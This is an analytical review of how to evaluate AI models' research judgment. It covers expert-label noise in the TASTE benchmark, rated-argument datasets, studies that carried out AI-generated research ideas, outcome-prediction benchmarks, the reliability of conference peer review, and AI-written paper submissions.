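If the experts' accuracy, q, is below about 72%, the model that looked 17 points worse than the experts is better than they are. For q to be 70%, two researchers would have to agree on the wrong proposal in about 18 of every 100 pairs, twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

The flip also requires the model not to share the preference, which is far from certain, since language models learn from what researchers write. Suppose 30 of 100 labels are wrong, and Fable 5 makes the same mistake on 15 of those 30. It agrees with 60 labels in total, so 45 of those must be correct. It is also right on the 15 pairs where it disagrees with a wrong label, so its true accuracy is 60%, which puts the researchers ahead again at 70%.

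The labels in TASTE may partly reflect a shared preference. All 10 researchers came from two organisations in the same field and worked from the same instructions. Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to complete. The researchers tended to favour the proposals that the models judged more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less easy to complete (−0.29 to −0.42 with ease). The models' own choices showed little correlation with novelty.

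This may reflect good judgment, because easy ideas are often already taken, or it may reflect a community's fashion. It may even come from the instructions given to raters, which were to penalise published ideas and not to worry if a project was slightly too long.

Fable 5 matched the label less often where most of the other researchers' comparisons opposed it, but this does not show that the researchers' errors are independent. The match rate was 64% on the 63 pairs where most comparisons supported the label and 56% on the 16 pairs where most opposed it. Independent errors with q at 87% predict rates of about 63% and 50%, but so do shared errors with q at 70%, because agreement among raters cannot reveal a mistake that they all make.

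Only evidence from outside the panel can do that, such as the results of carrying out the proposals. In the study that Kanke describes, the advantage experts saw in machine-written ideas disappeared once researchers carried them out, so there is some reason to worry that expert ratings may not predict results. Until someone carries out these proposals, TASTE is good evidence that Fable 5 predicts researchers' preferences less well than other researchers do, and weaker evidence that it is worse at recognising good research.

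### How much 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 10 points either side of a model's score. The raw gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is 17 points, with a margin of 13 points either way if the pairs are independent. But four proposals appear in 10 pairs each, accounting for 40 of the 92, so the pairs are not independent. A labeler who underrates one of these proposals can get 10 labels wrong. If the overlap makes the 92 pairs only as informative as 46 independent ones (a guess for illustration), the margin grows to 19 points and the gap could be zero.

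Baig and colleagues also scored the 52 pairs that contain none of the four. Researchers agreed with those labels about 70% of the time, and Fable 5 did so 62% of the time. The correction raises these figures to 82% and 69%, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 13. Which pairs they dropped under the cap also mattered. With random choices, the researchers' agreement on the remaining pairs ranged from 70% to 82%.

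Nearly all of the shortfall may come from the few pairs where the models gave too much weight to the question. On the 74 pairs of proposals from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions visible, and the researchers scored 76%. Correcting for disagreement among the experts raises these scores to 76% and 86%. But Fable 5 scored only 61% on the same pairs with the questions hidden, and choosing the better of two settings after seeing the results can easily mislead.

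The same caution applies to picking the best of 19 models. Their average score is 52%. If that were the true score of every model and their errors were independent, the top one would score about 61% by luck alone. Luck probably adds less than that here, because the models face the same pairs and their errors overlap. Fable 5's improvement with extra reasoning also suggests some real skill. Still, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the label accuracy at which Fable 5 and the researchers would switch places depends on that rate. At 70%, Fable 5 would be ahead if fewer than 82% of the labels were right.

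### Rating arguments instead of proposals

Expert ratings can be much more reliable when everything being judged is on the page. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests of conceptual reasoning, by which they mean reasoning about questions that neither experiment nor proof can practically settle. A dataset called LMCA, which carries 60% of the weight, contains 560 short texts that argue for a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and expert ratings of those arguments.

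In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), raters score each critique of a text on how central the attacked point is, how well the attack succeeds, and whether its claims are correct and clear, then give an overall rating from 0 to 1. One text claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry her. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what the aunt believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique places the hidden "ought" in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the experts rated it between 0.95 and 1.

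To test the ratings, four to six people independently rated 52 of the arguments and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. That is eight or nine minutes per argument, about twice what TASTE allowed per proposal. On a combined measure, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. The average includes each rater's own scores, which slightly favors the humans. Even so, these experts were closer to the final average before any discussion than GPT-5 was, whereas TASTE's researchers began near chance.

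Most of the large disagreements arose because the raters read a text differently or expected different levels of detail, and they settled all but three of them to within 0.3. They also largely agreed on how strong one argument was despite holding opposite views of its conclusion, so shared opinions about the conclusion cannot explain all of their agreement. However, one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every argument in the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

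LMCA has its own bias, which favours the models. Model-written arguments in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A model could score well by recognising the researchers' prose, without following the arguments.

Cooper and colleagues account for expert disagreement by estimating a ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a perfect judge would score about 85. The other two parts of the index have ceilings near 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. The top model, Claude Opus 5, scores 73.6 ± 2.1. This score can't be compared directly with TASTE's 60%, because guessing would score 0 here and 50% on TASTE. Like the formula, the ceiling doesn't account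 for mistakes the experts share, because it is estimated from their agreement.

Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, but TASTE scores show no such pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56% on TASTE, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released nine months later, scored 48%. Opus 5 leads the index but scored 51% on TASTE. Perhaps judging a finished argument has little in common with choosing a project. But TASTE's wide margins of error could also hide a steady improvement, and Opus 5's 51% is uncertain, since it scored 62% under the other wording.

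The rise is evidence against the idea that models are stuck on everything that only an expert can score. It is weaker evidence about choosing research problems, because researchers have to choose years before they see the result. Ease of checking may still matter within the index. One of its smaller parts is a set of 407 decision theory questions that, as Epoch AI notes, have objectively correct answers. Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, while the best models remain well below the ceiling on rated arguments. The decision theory questions may be easier, or models may have learned more from subjects in which someone could mark their answers. Models may already have some of the missing skill, since *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* offers evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate such arguments.

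## Check judgments against what happened when the work was done

Expert ratings of a research proposal are guesses about how the work will turn out, and an evaluator can test them by having someone do the work. Researchers at Stanford did this in two linked studies, and the ratings predicted the results poorly. Other researchers instead ask people and models to predict which of two methods did better in a real experiment. Only one such test included machine-learning experts, and they did no better than chance.

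### The ratings before anyone did the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) each propose a new way of prompting language models, which took them 5.5 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote competing proposals on the same seven topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked the roughly 200 that remained after duplicates were removed. The first author also picked a second set of the agent's proposals by hand. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style to hide whether a person or the agent had written it. 79 researchers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each.

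The reviewers rated the agent's top-ranked proposals as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a 10-point scale. Overall scores hardly differed (4.85 against 4.68), though the agent's hand-picked proposals scored 5.34. The human writers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

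The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the proposals, and checked those picks against the other half. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gives 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024, but those reviewers could see results. The best automated judge matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time, which is below the human figure, though that figure was only six points above chance.

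### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning who or what had written it. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote up the results in a short paper. Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas.

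| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the machine ideas than for the human ideas, and the machine ideas lost their advantage. The human ideas ended up ahead, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once, and 43 projects are too few to establish that the human ideas were better.

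Some of the fall in scores may be luck. The 24 machine ideas that researchers carried out had a first effectiveness score of 6.00, while the two full sets of machine proposals had averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas had scored slightly below the average for their set. If those differences were noise, it is better to measure the falls from the full averages. The machine ideas then fell by 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3, so 1.1 points of the original 1.8-point gap between the two falls would still need explaining.

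The difference seems to come mostly from what the reviewers could see. Before the work was done, they had to guess whether a method would succeed. One reviewer of a machine idea wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and said it would be a solid paper if the experiments worked. Afterwards, reviewers complained about weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Reviewers had also given some machine proposals credit for plans that were too expensive to carry out. One proposal included ratings from native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer found exciting, but the researcher who took it on had to use a language model as the judge. Six machine ideas had their human evaluation replaced in this way, and leaving those ideas out of the analysis did not change the conclusions.

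In the first study, reviewers' overall scores had correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A system that is good at sounding novel will score well with such reviewers. Their preference for novelty probably made a model look better at writing proposals in this study, whereas in TASTE a similar preference shared by the experts could have made models look worse at judging them.

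Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so these scores are little evidence of how well a current model's ideas would hold up. But the reviewers were human, and people probably still find it hard to rate an untried idea.

### How well the first scores predicted the second

The first ratings could still be used to identify the best ideas even if the average score fell, for example if every machine idea lost exactly two points. Si and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between the two overall scores within each group, which was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone who used the first ratings to choose the better of two ideas would be right about 47% of the time for machine ideas and 55% for human ideas.

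With so few ideas, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.32 for the machine ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas. Noise also weakens any correlation, by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first scores × reliability of second scores)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for scores that repeat exactly. Suppose it is 0.3 for the first scores and 0.6 for the second. These values are invented, but plausible given how much the reviewers disagreed. Even if the quality reviewers were trying to rate predicted the results perfectly, the observed correlation would be only √(0.3 × 0.6) = 0.42. The first ratings may therefore contain a real signal that a larger panel could recover. But a single panel of two to four reviewers per idea, which is what most evaluators can afford, gave almost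 no guidance about how the projects would turn out.

TASTE's labels could well predict outcomes better than the judgments of Si and colleagues' reviewers, because TASTE's raters were confident, had discussed the proposals and saw a wide gap in quality. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent longer on each proposal but worked alone.

### Labels taken from results

An outcome label records what happened when someone carried out the research, not what anyone thought of it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took such labels from conference papers. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and the task is to pick the method that did better. They compared two methods only if the same paper had tested both on at least three benchmarks. The correct answer is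 the method that won on more benchmarks, and ties are left out.

A language model extracted the methods and scores and made mistakes, such as treating a high error measure as a good result. Sixteen students checked the 1,585 test questions against the original papers. They found errors in 11% of the questions they sampled in the first of four rounds of cross-checking, and in 2.5% in the last. No panel of experts rating proposals is nearly that reliable, though the label shows only which method scored higher.

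GPT-4.1, with a tool for searching earlier papers, scored 51.9%. After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 older questions of the same kind, it scored 77%. A model earned credit only if it picked the right method in both orders of presentation, so Wen and colleagues are too harsh in describing the first score as no better than guessing. A model that changes its answer with the order is right in one of the two, so its average accuracy is higher than its score by half the share of such questions. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 20% of the questions (an invented figure), its average accuracy was 62%.

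### When the experts are close to chance

Wen and colleagues also asked 25 NLP researchers to answer 45 of the test questions, with five researchers on each of five topics. They spent nine minutes per question. The majority vote of each group of five was right on 22 questions (48.9%). The fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%), even though it had to be right in both orders and the researchers answered only once.

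The system's lead of 15.5 points, or seven questions, could be chance, because the 95% margin is about 20 points either way if the two sides' errors are independent. The evidence that the experts were close to guessing is stronger, because two other figures are consistent with that.

1. Wen and colleagues took the best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards, as a ceiling for human performance. That gave 60.0%. But five people tossing coins over nine questions would produce a best score of about 69% on average.
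2. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five coin-tossers would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

This matters for any claim that a model is "below expert judgment". One natural way to place a model is to ask how far it has come from guessing to the expert level:

(model − chance) / (experts − chance)

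The result is 0 for a guesser and 1 for an expert. On TASTE, Claude Fable 5 gets (60 − 50) / (77 − 50) = 0.37. On Wen and colleagues' 45 questions, the fine-tuned system gets (64.4 − 50) / (48.9 − 50) = −13, which is meaningless because the experts scored about the same as guessing. It would not matter if a model scored 45% there and so fell below the experts. The fine-tuned system's higher score shows only that it did better than people who could not do the task in nine minutes.

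Average accuracy can also hide what experts are good at. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well specialists and models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, with specialists answering questions from their own subfields. The specialists were right about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the specialists also rated how feasible each prediction was. They were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most feasible and 5% of the time on those they considered infeasible. The models had no comparable ability to tell when their predictions were reliable. Knowing which results you can predict, and running the experiment when you can't, is a large part of research judgment, so a human baseline for this kind of task should report accuracy at each level of confidence.

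### Prediction or memory

A model might answer these questions correctly because it has already read the results. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues included in every test question at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, limited the search tool to earlier papers, and left results out of the descriptions. They also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method did not lead the system to favour it. A language model suggested 289 other possible shortcuts, and the researchers tested the system on the questions where each one gives the wrong answer. The system met their threshold of 62% accuracy for 255 of them. It did lean somewhat towards complex and specialised methods.

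Their best check used unpublished results from the study in which researchers spent about 100 hours on each idea. Each of 33 pairs compared a new idea with the standard method it was meant to beat. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%), which is hard to tell from luck. Always picking the standard method might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs. The ICLR 2026 conference lists the same dataset and headline results under the title *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*. The labels come from public leaderboards on the website Papers with Code. The idea with the better leaderboard score wins, and the two scores must differ by at least about one standard deviation,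 so few pairs are close. The two scores may come from different papers with different set-ups, a problem that Wen and colleagues avoided.

Two small open models scored between 20% and 30%, around what guessing would score under the both-orders rule (25%). After fine-tuning, the better one, Qwen3-8B, scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Versions that also explained their choice scored about 71%. Mule and colleagues give no expert score, so we can't tell whether 61% would be good for a researcher.

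Their protection against leakage is weaker. They kept every test idea out of the fine-tuning data and checked by hand that the descriptions contained no results. But they drew the test ideas from the same years as the training ideas, so the papers could have been in a model's original training data. On a second test, with results reported in 2024 or later from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, the best fine-tuned version fell to 49.1% and GPT-5 to 46.0%. Memorization of the earlier papers could explain some of that drop, but so could the second test's unfamiliar fields and its cases where the results were close.

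A version of the small model also scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test questions. The June 2024 cutoff was chosen to suit GPT-4.1, but Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its training data may include some of the later papers. Before fine-tuning, the model scored only 20% on the test questions, which suggests that memory alone did not help it much.

### Forecasts by 2026 models

Newer studies run the experiments themselves instead of relying on the published record. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight old machine-learning competitions. Half of the proposals were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The models carried out every proposal, and five models then predicted each new score from the old score, the idea and the code.

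Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising which ideas were meant to harm performance. Bansal and colleagues report an R² of 0.49 between Opus 5.5's predicted changes and the real ones, which is a correlation of 0.7. All five models predicted smaller changes than actually happened. As with execution scores, the results varied greatly by task. R² for Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.94 on spotting toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

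Models predict better when they have seen related results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of real experiments from nine research environments. Giving models the lessons from earlier experiments in an environment raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results there by 0.27. In some comparisons, this helped more than switching to another model. A researcher who has spent a year on a project remembers such lessons, so when she is compared with a model, either both should have them or neither should.

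Kanke comes closest to repeating Si and colleagues' design with current models. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent NLP papers and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. For each experiment, they named a specific result, such as a gain of at least 5 points, and gave the probability that it would occur. They also ranked the experiments in each set. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and other models assessed the results.

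The forecasts were better than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of the five more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it beat the experiment the model had written down first. That is a fairly weak result for models that can carry out nearly all of these experiments. But no people made forecasts in either Kanke's study or Bansal and colleagues', and given the experts' 48.9%, it would be rash to assume that people would have done better.

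### What an outcome label leaves out

Outcome labels exist only where an outcome can be measured. Wen and colleagues removed papers that aimed to understand or rethink a topic, because these have no winning method. Much of what people mean by research judgment concerns this kind of work, including deciding whether an odd observation deserves an explanation.

Published comparisons also favour ideas that worked, because papers usually introduce methods that beat their rivals and failures mostly go unpublished. If the new method wins in 80% of pairs (an invented figure), a forecaster who can tell which method is new can score 80% by always picking it. Wen and colleagues' system was about as accurate when the older method won, which suggests it didn't rely on this shortcut. By contrast, nearly all of Mule and colleagues' models strongly favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, and one sometimes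 justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" when the description contained no date. Running every proposal, as Bansal and colleagues and Kanke did, removes the problem.

A poor result may also reflect poor execution. In Si and colleagues' second study, reviewers rated the code for human and machine ideas equally good and equally faithful to the proposals. But people spent an average of 94 hours on machine ideas and 113 on human ideas, and we can't easily tell whether the machine ideas needed less time or got less care. Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of execution directly by having two models carry out the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas, which left real choices to the model, and runs that failed or stopped early. Execution errors therefore matter little when the idea is a precise change to a program,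 but probably matter a good deal in an open-ended project. Random execution errors have the same effect as other label noise.

A harder problem is that a model can raise its success rate by being cautious. In Kanke's study, the result named in advance occurred in 52% of the sound experiments proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but in only 25% of those proposed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Success rates alone are a poor measure of the models' judgment here, because the two OpenAI models usually set themselves a stricter test. They also proposed two-thirds of the experiments that the reviewing models considered both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper. In one case, four sets of proposals contained much the same experiment. Three required a difference of 5 points and succeeded, while the fourth required 8 and failed, but the reviewing models thought all four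 results supported the idea. Half of the sound experiments that missed their target were still informative.

Finally, predicting which method will win is a different skill from choosing a problem. The researcher whose model got worse at arithmetic might have predicted correctly that the 5% mixture would come out ahead. She could still have been wrong to spend a month on the arithmetic problem if one of the four other oddities on her list mattered more, and she couldn't have learned that from a benchmark score.

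## Use acceptance by conferences and journals

Peer reviewers consider whether a problem was worth taking up, which a benchmark comparing two methods does not measure. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, score each paper on soundness, presentation and contribution. An acceptance therefore partly reflects the choice of problem, mixed in with how well the authors did the work and wrote it up.

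Some evaluators submit AI-written papers and count an acceptance as a success. Others test whether a model can predict past decisions. The reliability of both methods depends on how often a second set of reviewers would have decided the same way.

### How often two committees agree

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at an experiment they ran as NeurIPS programme chairs in 2014. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers.

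| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees split on 43 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the results were similar. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

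The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, the same rate at which researchers agreed with the labels in TASTE. The committees' agreement is less impressive because both rejected most papers. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have agreed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on TASTE.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

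score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general harshness + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

After scores were corrected for reviewers' harshness, the remaining variation came almost equally from the part shared by all reviewers of a paper (1.28) and the part that was one reviewer's opinion (1.27). If the opinions of three reviewers were independent, averaging would cancel much of the difference between them, and the average scores of two committees should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced each other when they discussed a paper, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

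Like TASTE's raters, the committees could agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of both committees simply counting each paper's references. There may not even be a right answer. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that co-authors also disagree about the quality of their joint papers.

### What one acceptance is worth

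In the 2021 experiment, each committee accepted about 23% of papers. A paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality, but a second committee would still reject about half of the accepted papers. A more selective venue may not be more reliable, since the analysis of the 2021 data suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary.

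Reviewers also miss errors that anyone could check. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that an analysis of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 found made-up citations in 51. The company behind the analysis has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a citation checker, but whether a cited paper exists is a question of fact.

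### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The best-known acceptance of an AI-written paper was at an ICLR 2025 workshop. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, and they usually accept a larger share of papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to the workshop, which reviewed 43 in total. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

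*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same work, reports an acceptance rate of 70% for the workshop and 32% for the main ICLR conference. The team itself judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

People didn't edit the papers, but they made several important choices.

1. The team gave the system the workshop's theme, which was negative and unexpected results in deep learning.
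2. The system proposed about 20 ideas. The team then changed its instructions to favour real-world applications and got about 20 more.
3. The team picked three of the 40 or so ideas, based on fit with the theme and "potential interest".
4. The system carried out each idea several times from different random starting points, and the team submitted the best paper for each idea.

Steps 3 and 4 involve research judgment. According to the 2025 account, the team chose the final papers for their coherence and scientific quality. The selection sounds more mechanical in the later account, where the criteria are whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code worked and did what the idea described, and whether the formatting was correct.

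Yamada and colleagues reply that without any selection the system would have written the same papers, along with many others, at greater cost. That is true, and it is a good answer to whether the system can write an acceptable paper at all. It doesn't show that the system has judgment, because a researcher who produces 40 ideas and can't tell which three to pursue lacks judgment.

The successful paper is also weak evidence that the system chose a good hypothesis. The system expected that a penalty during training would help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty didn't help and sometimes did harm, which suited a workshop on negative results. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The reviewers mainly criticized other things, such as the lack of a clear reason why the penalty should work.

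### How extra submissions raise the odds

If each of n papers passes independently with probability p, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses three values of p: the chance that a NeurIPS committee accepts a paper another committee rejected (15%), the main ICLR conference's acceptance rate (32%) and the workshop's (70%).

| Chance per paper | 1 paper | 3 papers | 10 papers |
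|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 80% |
| 32% | 32% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A team with ten papers that one committee has already rejected would thus have an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted by another. The true figure is probably lower, because papers from one system tend to share weaknesses. In the 2014 experiment, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee did, so having two chances raised the acceptance rate from 26% to 39%.

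Choosing papers before submission has a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a system's papers are good enough for a workshop. If the team submits three papers at random, there is a 27% chance that at least one is good enough. If it instead has five papers for each of three ideas, and submits the best one for each idea, the chance rises to 79%, the same as if it had submitted all 15. This assumes the team can always recognise a good paper.

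Reporting only the success can even reverse which system the evidence favors. If the workshop accepts 70% of a stronger system's papers and 30% of a weaker system's, the stronger system is more likely to get at least one of three papers accepted (97% against 66%). But the weaker system is more than twice as likely to get exactly one accepted (44% against 19%), which is what happened. Three papers are too few to tell the two systems apart, since one acceptance in three is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. A reader should still ask how many papers a team submitted, and how many it wrote.

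### Later cases

In October 2026, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reported that its AI system's developers had submitted a single paper to the main conference of ALIFE 2026, which covers artificial life, and that the organisers had accepted it as a talk. With only one submission, repeated attempts cannot explain the acceptance, although judging how selective the conference was would also require its acceptance rate. But researchers used the system as a tool, checked the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript. They also chose the topic, an extension of a particular method for training neural networks. The acceptance is therefore evidence that the system is a useful assistant, but it hardly tests the system's ability to choose a problem.

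Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, required AI authors. According to its organisers in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), AI agents also reviewed the papers, and people served as co-authors and additional reviewers. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of the accepted papers, reports that the conference accepted 48 of about 250 submissions (19%). Only five of the 48 were fully AI-generated. We can't calculate a success rate for fully AI-generated papers without knowing how many were submitted.

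The reviewers at Agents4Science were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 that had seen sample ICLR reviews, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). The Jr. AI Scientist system, which also entered the conference, tries to improve on an existing paper that a person supplies, which again leaves much of the choice of problem to people.

Some reported "acceptances" involve no conference or journal. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports acceptance rates for its system of 91.9% from one automated reviewer and 72.1% from another, so the result depends substantially on the choice of reviewer.

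Automated reviewers can also be lenient. Yamada and colleagues built one and compared its decisions with those of ICLR 2025. They consider it comparable to human reviewers because both had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66%. But it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas the second NeurIPS committees accepted only 15% of the papers that the first had rejected. It also accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Since those made up about 44% of the test, it would have accepted about 66% of papers overall (0.83 × 44 + 0.52 × 56). ScientistTwo's developers used different reviewers, which may be stricter, but a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality until someone has measured how often those reviewers accept bad papers.

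### Training a model on journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use acceptance as a label. They took 120 recent articles from management journals and had a language model turn each into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, authors and journal. Experts had sorted the journals into four prestige tiers, and the task was to predict the tier from the pitch. Each tier had 30 pitches, so random guessing would be 25% accurate.

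Gong and colleagues tested 11 leading models from March 2026, 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers. They also fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers.

| Who predicted the tier | Share correct |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
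| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Experts, majority vote (31 ties left out) | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The most accurate fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, is small enough to train in about an hour on one chip. It beat the experts' majority vote by 17.6 points.

The comparison with the fine-tuned models is not entirely fair to the experts. The experts rated the quality of each idea, but the label is based on where the article appeared. The models were trained on thousands of examples of this label, while the experts had no practice predicting it. Half of the experts finished the survey in about 15 minutes or less, roughly two minutes per pitch.

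The four-tier format also hides a good deal of skill. A judge who ranks all the pitches perfectly but places each one a tier too high, except those already in the top tier, gets only the top tier right and scores 25%, the same as guessing. Many of the models made errors of this kind. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier.

When Gong and colleagues instead asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, models without fine-tuning did much better. GPT-5.2 was right on 78.7% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 from about chance to 55.0% on the four tiers, but only from 76.0% to 84.3% on pairs. Much of the gain on the four tiers probably came from learning where the boundaries lie. The experts may also have had trouble placing the boundaries, since they agreed moderately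 on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the exact tier. They did not take the pairwise test, so it is unknown whether they would beat the models on it.

The 31% four-tier score shows how scoring can make judgment look weaker than it is. Alone, it would suggest that leading models can barely tell a strong management idea from a weak one. The pairwise scores suggest that they can tell them apart, if a journal's tier reflects the strength of the idea.

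### Judgment or the journals' habits

Gong and colleagues believe that fine-tuning taught the models scientific taste, and that the models had lacked it only because nobody had given them suitable labels. They repeated the experiment in seven other social sciences. The best fine-tuned model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), while the leading models without fine-tuning scored about 32%. Shortening the pitch to a statement of 40 to 60 words lowered the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 still scored 46.7% on the new ones. The fine-tuned models, unlike the experts, also tended to be more confident when they were right.

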